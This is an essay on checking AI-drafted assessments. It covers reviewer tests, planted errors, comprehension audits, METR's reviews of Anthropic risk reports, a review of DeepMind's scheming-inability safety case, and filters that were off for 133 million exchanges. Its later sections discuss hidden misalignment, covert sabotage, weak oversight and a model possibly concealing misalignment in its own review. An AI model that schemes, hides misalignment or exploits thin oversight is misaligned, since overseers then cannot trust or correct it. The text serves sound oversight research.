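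Some researchers disclose this limit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety analysis of how AI companies use their own models, relied on an AI to suggest scenarios, which people then reviewed. It warns that this "can skew which scenarios and patterns get considered" and presents the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second AI model helps. Collier and colleagues compared four models from the ChatGPT 3.5 era and found that each covered somewhat different hazards, so combining them would have produced a fuller list. But *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which asked newer models to criticise cancer research, found that the models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts named different ones that complemented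 each other. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that models have grown more alike, but it suggests asking a second person before a second model.

### What would separate the two views

Both views can be partly right. Suppose a project has 100 serious issues. On Siddique's figures, the AI's draft contains 65 of them, including about 10 that an engineer working alone would have missed. Of the 35 issues missing from the draft, the engineer would have found about 30 alone but finds only 3 when reviewing the draft. Starting from the draft therefore adds about 10 issues and loses about 27, so the engineer ends up with about 17 fewer than when working alone.

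For the AI draft to break even, the reviewer would still need to find 20 of those 30, or two-thirds. If the reviewer found more, the draft would widen the search. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of their ability to find missing hazards people keep after reading a draft. Siddique assumes they keep about a tenth, but nobody seems to have measured this in safety engineering.

Experiments that plant false statements in a draft, like those with doctors, can't measure whether reviewers miss hazards the draft leaves out, because every planted error is on the page. To test this, researchers would need a project whose hazards they already know, perhaps from later accidents that the AI has not read about. They could give some engineers an AI draft with several of those hazards missing, and have others work without AI for the same length of time. A third group could list hazards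 before seeing the draft. Researchers would mainly compare how often each group raised the missing hazards, counting these separately from the hazards in the draft. They should repeat the test with a generous schedule and a rushed one, since the results may differ.

They should also rank the hazards by seriousness beforehand. In a simple count, a draft that led the official to notice ten minor nuisances but overlook the flooded road would look like an improvement.

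## What would show that a review was real?

Suppose the agency's log shows that the official reviewing the solvent-plant assessment kept the file open for two days, changed 11 sentences and approved the result. The official could have produced that log by thinking hard about the site or by only correcting punctuation. To tell which happened, the agency has to ask for something that a person who only skimmed the draft would struggle to supply, such as a list of hazards the official wrote before the draft arrived, or a correct explanation of why the tanks are safe.

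### Judging before reading

The quickest step takes perhaps an hour. Before opening the draft, the official studies the application and a map, lists the hazards that come to mind and writes down a provisional view of the site. Because the list is made first, the draft can't narrow it. If the official wrote "flood cuts off the road" and the draft never mentions the road, the omission is easy to spot.

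Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system advised them on three cases and got the last one wrong. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged it afterwards. But the first group then saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or change their answers. After that, only 43.2 percent were right, not significantly more than the 34.2 percent in the other group. So an agency should keep the official's first list and ask for a reason whenever the official drops something from it.

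Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also makes people resist good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their own. They took no longer over each case. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, found average scores of 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when the doctor did and 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant, though doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

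The AI in both studies was at least as good as the people, so the people had little to gain from resisting it. Judging first should help more on tasks where the AI is weak, and finding hazards that the AI left out may be one of them. None of these experiments measured whether people noticed a hazard missing from a long document.

Staff may dislike having to think before they accept AI advice, even where it works. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that this requirement reduced overreliance more than explanations did. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that users in the earlier study gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. An agency that chose its review software by staff satisfaction might well remove the requirement.

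### Opening the source

A reviewer can trace a claim by comparing it with the document it cites. The wrong leak rate in the Idaho chapter looked plausible on its own but was obviously wrong when compared with the design document.

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, the British public-sector practitioner Karl Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not certified them. The opposing lawyers discovered this by obtaining an independent transcript, finding 39 discrepancies and contacting the transcriber. Reading the false transcripts more carefully would probably not have exposed them.

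There is also some experimental evidence, although the reviewers were AI systems. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, and logged every line of the companies' accounts that the model looked up. In the main comparison, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. It had looked up no such line in the 16 reviews where it let a wrong figure through.

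People are less reliable once they have the source open. The dermatologists in Chanda's study often gave up a right answer when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. A stricter check would have the reviewer write down the source's figure before seeing the draft's and comparing the two. This applies the judge-first method to a single fact, and a reviewer could not pass it just by clicking a link.

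Even a perfect check is wasted if the agency then publishes a different version. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, another of Hopkins's cases, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court about finding fabricated authorities in an AI draft and preparing a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. Hopkins wants approval to apply to one specific version, so that any later change is visible.

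### Choosing what to check

Tracing all 400 claims in the solvent-plant draft would take 67 hours at ten minutes each, so the official has to choose which ones to check. If 2 percent of claims are wrong and a check always reveals the error, finding each error takes an average of 500 minutes, or just over eight hours. A check is worth making if the error would take longer than that to correct later.

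The official can find the claims each conclusion depends on by asking which ones would reverse it if they were false. An applicant who can guess which claims these are might be careful with them and careless elsewhere, so the official should also check some claims at random. Even if 36 random claims all turn out to be true, the official can be 95 percent confident only that the draft contains no more than about 30 false ones.

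An assistant could do some of this checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) separates work that someone can verify against fixed criteria, such as extracting a loan balance, from work that involves choosing between defensible assumptions. The signer would keep the second kind. But when two people applied the scheme to 20 invented cases, both placed only 12 firmly in one category, so deciding what to delegate also takes some judgment.

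### Planting errors

Airports check whether screeners are paying attention by using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices the image, then reveals that it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that an airport would otherwise learn little about its detection rate. An agency could similarly alter ten facts in a copy of a draft assessment and count how many its reviewer catches.

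*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientific papers, offers a good design. It used one clean copy of each paper and three altered copies with about four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The clean copy showed how often a reviewer reported errors that were not there, and the small number of errors per copy kept the test fairly realistic.

Planted errors can also test whether a reviewer notices omissions, if the tester deletes text instead of changing it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first set was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by removing passages such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best AI system caught 71 of the 100. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. For the solvent plant, the tester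 should delete a paragraph about road access as well as change a flood height.

These tests must be large to measure an individual reviewer's performance reliably. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport screeners, also recommends pooling data over time and using a large, representative library of threats. An agency with few reviews could still pool the results to measure its whole process.

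Planting good errors in a draft to test reviewers takes an expert's time, and somebody has to make sure they are all removed before the assessment is published. A manager who wants a high score can plant easy errors. Reviewers who know that a draft contains ten planted errors may stop looking after they find the tenth. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, so a reviewer may catch a different share of each.

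### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can produce a rough estimate without any plants. Suppose they read the same draft without conferring. One finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer's six errors work as a small test of the first reviewer, who caught four of them, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer also caught two-thirds of all the errors in the draft, then those eight errors are two-thirds of the total:

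Estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

One reviewer found eight errors and the other found six, including four that both found, so together they found ten different errors. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, so about two remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no easier for the other to find than any other error. In practice both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the earlier example of a draft with four obvious errors and four subtle ones, each reviewer finds 4.8 errors on average and 3.6 appear on both lists. With those averages, the formula gives a total of 6.4 errors, although the draft contains eight. The reviewers would have found six between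 them, so they would estimate that 0.4 remained when there were actually two.

Errors that neither reviewer could notice don't affect the estimate. Suppose the draft in the first example also omits the flooded road and four other hazards, and neither reviewer can notice any of these five omissions. Their lists still contain eight and six errors with four in common, so the formula still gives 12. The true total is 17, and seven errors remain unfound instead of two. Litvak's seven deletions show how this can happen even with a much larger group of reviewers, though those reviewers were all AI systems.

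The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on water and the other on noise, because they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. Small numbers make the estimate unstable. With three errors in common instead of four, the estimated total rises to 16, and the number that neither reviewer found rises from two to five. If both reviewers read the whole draft, an agency should treat the estimate as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

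### An objector and a signer who explains

A second reviewer may assume that the first one was careful. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, by the blogger behavioralengineer, describes a monitoring study in which pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer failures of an automated system than people working alone. An agency could avoid this by giving the second reviewer a different job, writing the best case against approval. The signer would then have to answer that case.

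The evidence for this remedy is mostly anecdotal. The lawyers who found 39 discrepancies in the transcripts were on the other side of the case, and so was Kate Talmor, who looked up HHS's articles on body literacy. That gave them a reason to search, which a colleague would not have if asked for a quick second look. But an objector paid for each objection will supply trivial ones, and a contractor who wants more work from the agency may go easy on it. Paying a flat fee and letting project opponents choose the objector would reduce both risks. If the objector also needs two days, the review will cost the agency twice as much.

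The signer can also provide evidence by writing a page of reasons without AI help. For the solvent plant, the page would name the facts the approval depends on, the strongest objection and why it failed, and anything in the draft that the signer rejected. The accounting procedure proposed by Huang and colleagues ends with a similar document, in which the accountant explains which AI advice they accepted and refused. Huang and colleagues have not tested whether the document improves judgment, and they warn that mandatory checks can become a formality.

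An AI system could write that page too, but it is much harder to fake an answer to an unexpected question in person.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using such questions to test whether people understand work that AI did for them. The proposal concerns code and experiments at AI companies, where approval can also become a formality. The audit has the following steps.

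1. Outside auditors with expert knowledge spend weeks learning how the company works. They then choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They may choose it at random, because it is important, or because something suggests that nobody reviewed it closely.
2. The auditors study the work and prepare questions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram.
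3. The people responsible for the work answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.
4. The auditors grade the answers as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

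How well the team must know the material depends on the subject. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and they must know the findings and the analysis of results well. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. Different people can answer different questions, but at least one person must know the answer for every important aspect, and the team fails if there is a single critical gap.

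After a failure, the company must stop developing the work and pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The company may not discipline the people who answered badly, because they would otherwise have a reason to hide what they don't know.

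One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software that ranks experimental runs and automatically promotes the best. The team lead describes the design well and says the software excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. Nobody can say whether it has ever promoted an incomplete run. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change to the code and the usual measures all looked good.

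In another invented case, an engineer passes the audit despite a flawed analysis of an odd test result, because the engineer can explain what happened and admits the flaw when questioned. The audit measures understanding, so a team can pass it and still be wrong. Likewise, an official who fully understood the solvent-plant assessment might approve a bad site.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature and propose a pilot at a leading AI company. If one in ten pieces of work would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one failure. They estimate that a pilot of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. If the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether this was because the staff understood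 their work or because the auditors asked the wrong questions. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may also hesitate to fail it.

A permitting agency could use this method too. Courts will rarely let a challenger question an official, but nothing in the *Morgan* cases stops an agency from questioning its own officials. An auditor might ask the solvent-plant official how the fire brigade would reach the site during a flood, and put the permit on hold if the official didn't know. A full audit would take 45 hours, nearly three times as long as the official's two-day review, so the agency could do it only for a sample of decisions or in a much shorter form.

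### Indicators that are easy to game

Most organisations will look first at numbers they already collect, such as the time spent on each case. These are sometimes useful as warnings. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, for example, has not read the patient's file. But a normal value is very weak evidence that a review was real.

| Indicator | When to worry | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
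| Time with the file open | A few seconds for a long document | Leave the file open during lunch |
| Share of drafts changed or rejected | Almost none, from a tool with known faults | Make trivial edits or reject sound drafts |
| Number of comments | A sharp fall as drafts get longer | Comment on wording |
| Sources opened | Key sources that nobody opened | Click every link without reading |
| Planted errors caught | A low rate | Plant easy errors or warn the reviewer |
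| Written reasons | Reasons that would fit any project | Have an AI system write them |

Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, the share of code changes with no detectable AI use that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of these changes fell by more than half, which a manager who tracked only the share reviewed would have missed. The fall suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but it doesn't prove it, since some of the code may have needed fewer comments.

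Neither a low nor a high override rate is enough to show that a review was real. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 percent of the time with RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only about 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The low override rate is worrying in this case because outsiders know how often the software is wrong. But a higher rate would not necessarily be better. The radiologists who judged first disagreed with the AI more often even when it was right, and behavioralengineer describes a study of bail decisions in which most human overrides did worse than the algorithm. If an agency told its officials to reject 10 percent of drafts, they would meet that target whatever the quality of the drafts.

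### When review costs more than writing

An AI draft saves time only if reading, checking and repairing it takes less time than writing by hand. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced an attempt in less than five minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39 percent of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61 percent from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, only 11 percent less than without AI. On these figures, using AI takes longer than doing the work by hand if more than 72 percent of its drafts need a complete redo. Current models would fail less often, but experts would still spend the 109 minutes on review.

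In a 2025 study by the research group METR, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Hopkins gives the hypothetical case of a tool that saves 10 minutes of drafting but adds 15 minutes of checking for an experienced colleague.

Any time saved also has to exceed the time needed to correct the extra errors. Lijo reanalysed the field experiment in which consultants did worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in its use finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but 60 percent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 percent of those without it. That is about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer, so using the AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would take less time than that to correct.

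For the solvent plant, ten hours of reading and 67 hours of tracing claims come to 77 hours, or about two working weeks. A team would almost certainly need longer to write 300 pages by hand, so using an AI draft would probably save time even with a complete check of the facts. Adding a site visit, an objector and the signer's own reasons would reduce the saving, though a careful agency would want some of these for a hand-written assessment too.

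For short documents, checking an AI draft can take longer than writing the document without AI. An official who knows a site might write a two-page categorical exclusion in half an hour, using facts they have already confirmed. Checking six claims in an AI version would take an hour. It also matters who does the checking. An AI draft may save a junior employee a day but take up an afternoon for the agency's only hydrologist. If every project in the office now needs that afternoon, the hydrologist will soon have to skip some of the checks.

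## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' risk reports?

An AI company that publishes a risk report is in much the same position as a developer that writes the environmental statement for its own project, except that the AI company largely chooses who examines its report and how much they see.

Anthropic has let the research group METR review several of its reports. METR agreed that the risks it examined were low, but in one case it found that Anthropic's evidence did not show that the risk was low. A separate team, working mostly from published documents, found larger gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case.

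### How Anthropic makes a risk report

Anthropic piloted the format in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions on their own was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic named the report's four authors and the two employees who led an internal review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from inside the company, the internal reviewers had all the information the authors had, checked the facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote a critique. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, received an unredacted version and could put questions to many parts of the company. Both sets of reviewers disputed some details but accepted the conclusion.

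The first full report under Anthropic's current policy, its *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February 2026. It runs to 102 pages and covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use. It deals with four dangers: AI models that sabotage the organisations using them, automated research that advances science faster than society can handle, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with new ones. For each danger, Anthropic described how the harm might occur, what its models could do and which safeguards it had, and then rated the risk in words.

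Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It then concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. That may be true, but a permit applicant could make the same argument for nearly any project.

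The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to 15 July, is 186 pages long. Its misalignment section makes eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

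Laying out the claims separately helps a critic see which ones most affect the conclusion. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 percent chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 percent chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is then 0.8 percent. If the chance of hidden misalignment is actually 10 percent, the result is 4 percent, and Anthropic could have described both situations in the same words.

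Another of the eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the important ways harm could happen. US transport officials make a similar claim when they certify that an impact statement omits nothing important. A reviewer can't test either claim by checking only the statements in the document.

### What Claude did

Anthropic's August report has a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", straight after the overall rating of misalignment risk. Claude is the family of models being assessed for misalignment. The February report has an appendix on why the company trusts its automated evaluation and monitoring, so automated tools also supplied some of the evidence.

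None of this shows that AI wrote either report, and length and smooth prose would be poor evidence that it did. Under Anthropic's policy, subject-matter experts do the drafting. The title pages of the 2026 reports, unlike that of the 2025 pilot, name no individual authors, so readers cannot tell from them who wrote which part.

Claude's review is at least labelled, so readers can decide how much weight to give it. Its approval should count for little, because a misaligned model that was good at hiding its misalignment would probably approve the assessment just as a well-behaved one would. A specific criticism is more useful because people can check it, whatever Claude's motives. If Claude says that a conclusion does not follow from a test, for example, they can look at the test themselves, though they would still have to ask what Claude had chosen not to mention.

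### Sixteen employees and one question

METR's most critical review concerns the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered in the report, could not take over the work of AI researchers, and that the risk of it automating any other dangerous field was therefore very low too. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

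The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The results would therefore have been the same whether all 16 employees believed the chance was 40 percent or zero. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats this as a significant flaw, because an answer of "below 50 percent" doesn't show that the chance is "very low" without other evidence.

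Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

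METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign that anyone had pressed the employees hard. But a company that questions only the people who gave worrying answers will correct only the mistakes that overstate the risk. If two of the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

The wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems. It was more concerned about whether employees can judge such things at all, because its earlier experiments had made it doubt that people accurately estimate AI's effect on their work.

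The argument had weaknesses besides the survey answers. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other fields, so trouble there would give early warning of trouble in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. METR also pointed out that AI could be dangerous well before it automates research completely. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become very fast.

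METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR's evidence can reassure a reader who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But the executives who approved the report in February could not have relied on the months of public use that followed. A US court reviewing an agency's decision would not let the agency's lawyers fill such a gap with later evidence, and a reader judging Anthropic's sign-off has good reason to be just as strict.

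The review led to changes. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered its final text on 27 April. By then it expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer, so it wrote a second version of the review without that objection. It also recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more people and let them give any percentage. METR's agreement did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the February report did not cover.

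### Two reviews of the August report

METR's two reviews of the August report drew on very different amounts of evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusions followed from the stated evidence, but not whether Anthropic had described the underlying data correctly, because they had no access to it.

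In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR's October verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic had raised its own rating for this risk in August, so the conclusion METR affirmed was less reassuring than February's.

METR had much more information for its review of the section on automated research, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

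The two views are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does. The disagreement still matters, because a warning threshold is not much use if people cannot agree on whether it has been reached, and here two well-informed parties could not rule out different answers. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a company that sets the threshold, revises it and then judges whether its own models have reached it needs an outside check more than most.

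Progress towards the threshold had also become harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded review of the company's report on a personal blog, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. It found Anthropic noticeably less sure of its rating for automated research than before.

The November review also came out almost four months after the date it describes. An official who evaluates an applicant's draft can refuse to adopt it, but METR's findings arrived too late to affect the approval of the August report. They could still change what Anthropic writes next, and perhaps what it does.

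### What the company could remove

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, the survey questions, internal reviews and answers from staff | Veto and redaction, neither used | The evidence did not establish "very low" risk |
| August report, misalignment | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Methodology |
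| August report, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Models may have crossed the early-warning threshold |

A company with a veto over publication could release only the favourable reviews. During the February review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish an unflattering result, which is better evidence of good faith than a favourable review would have been. METR still wanted future agreements to drop the veto and keep only the right to redact.

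For its March review of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version, which included five passages missing from the public one. METR also asked the company more than two dozen questions about the report. This access lets a reviewer judge whether the public version gives a fair impression, even if other readers cannot.

In November, redaction became a much bigger obstacle for readers. Alongside its review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

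Companies have a serious reason to redact evidence that would show rivals how to build more capable systems sooner, because publishing it could increase the risk under review. But commercial and dangerous secrets overlap heavily at an AI company, and readers can't tell which kind a given redaction covers.

To remedy this, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second expert might therefore have read the same evidence differently. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer,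 but readers still cannot check the hidden evidence themselves.

The October review has the opposite weakness. Anthropic removed nothing from it, perhaps partly because the reviewers had seen so little that was secret.

### DeepMind's case and the oversight it left undefined

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review with far less developer contact than METR had. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the published safety case, or roughly four months of one person's work.

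Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the reviewers wouldn't influence each other's objections. The team then worked out what the case was meant to cover, checked its logic, and built its own model of the system and of the ways it could cause harm. Two members each took one half of the argument, looked for anything that might defeat it, and then criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for a conclusion that conflicts with the developer's. It brainstormed plausible alternatives and developed the three most promising.

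DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm covertly only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. It says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, lacked at least one of these, and concludes that the model could not cause severe harm in this way. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers concentrated on whether they were.

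They looked for cases in which someone had caused severe harm without hiding anything, and offered two. In each, one bad change got past the ordinary checks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

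Both examples are good, but CrowdStrike is the stronger one. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The CrowdStrike incident clearly meets that definition, but Knight Capital's reported loss was less than half that amount. DeepMind could also reply that "severe" in its other work means harm to humanity, which neither incident came close to. That reply would save the premise, but the safety case would then not cover a disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike's.

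The most damaging objection is to DeepMind's argument about human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same skill. It described its support for this as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been enough.

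DeepMind's case also covered "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, for what, or who would check its work. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The argument depends on comparing the oversight of people with the oversight of an AI, but the case does not describe how the AI would be overseen. If an AI submits 500 code changes a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the AI is formally under human oversight, but that review won't prevent damage as well as the oversight of a human employee does.

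DeepMind's own work will also make the safety case out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe because it lacked certain abilities, and DeepMind is trying to build some of them, since a more useful assistant generally understands its situation better. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observation would invalidate it. Otherwise, a manager could keep relying on it after the facts had changed.

These findings do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for its unusually clear argument and for publishing its tests. They could find the gaps partly because the argument was explicit, and they would have had much less to criticize in a short, vague report.

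### 133 million unfiltered exchanges

All these reviewers worked mainly from arguments and evidence that a company chose to show them. Anthropic's August report discloses a fact that was not in anyone's evidence.

In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its main safeguards against people using its more capable models to make known chemical or biological weapons. The filters are separate AI systems that screen exchanges for dangerous content. In August, the company disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

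The company said it had not noticed the gap earlier. According to the blog that examined the August report, the company also raised its risk rating for this danger from February's "very low but not negligible", though to no higher than "low". The 133 million figure counts unfiltered exchanges, not attempts to make a weapon, and most contractors presumably had no interest in making one.

Nobody could have found this gap by reading the February report. Its description of the filters could have been accurate for ordinary customers and still wrong for contractors. Anthropic did mention that it vetted some users by hand and exempted them from the filters, so an alert reader would have known that some exchanges went unscreened, but would have assumed that someone had decided on each exemption. The executives who approved the report could have read every page, questioned the experts and signed in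 good faith, and the rating would still have rested on a mistake.

METR had not reviewed the February sections on weapons. Anthropic's own staff did not know about the gap, so METR might well have missed it too if it had reviewed those sections using the kind of material it received for automated research, such as survey questions and internal reviews.

Someone would have had to examine the system instead of the document to find the gap. They could have sent a harmless test message, one the filters should block, through every route into the model, including the one contractors used. Or they could have compared the number of exchanges that should have passed through the filters in one month with the number the filters recorded. A shortfall of 12 million would have been hard to overlook, and an outside reviewer could ask for both totals without seeing anyone's conversations.

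In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz acknowledged that Anthropic did not have to publish most of this. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to admit to all of them. He therefore came to view it somewhat more favourably, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst". Readers can't test that assumption by studying Anthropic's report, just as they couldn't have found the missing filters in February.

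## Can AI help people check a safety case that AI wrote?

Anthropic's outside reviewers could read its 186-page August report in about a day. An AI system could write a safety case of 5,000 pages, which would take a person four working weeks to read at two minutes a page. Parts of it might depend on mathematics that only a few specialists can follow. By the time anyone finished reading, the company might have changed the system being assessed and generated a new version of the case. Whoever signs off on such a case will probably need AI to help check it.

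Scalable oversight methods are meant to break a question that a person can't judge into smaller questions that they can. In experiments, these methods have sometimes helped human judges but have not made the judges reliable. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### From 5,000 pages to one wiring diagram

The simplest method is critique, in which an AI model lists faults in the draft and a person checks each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

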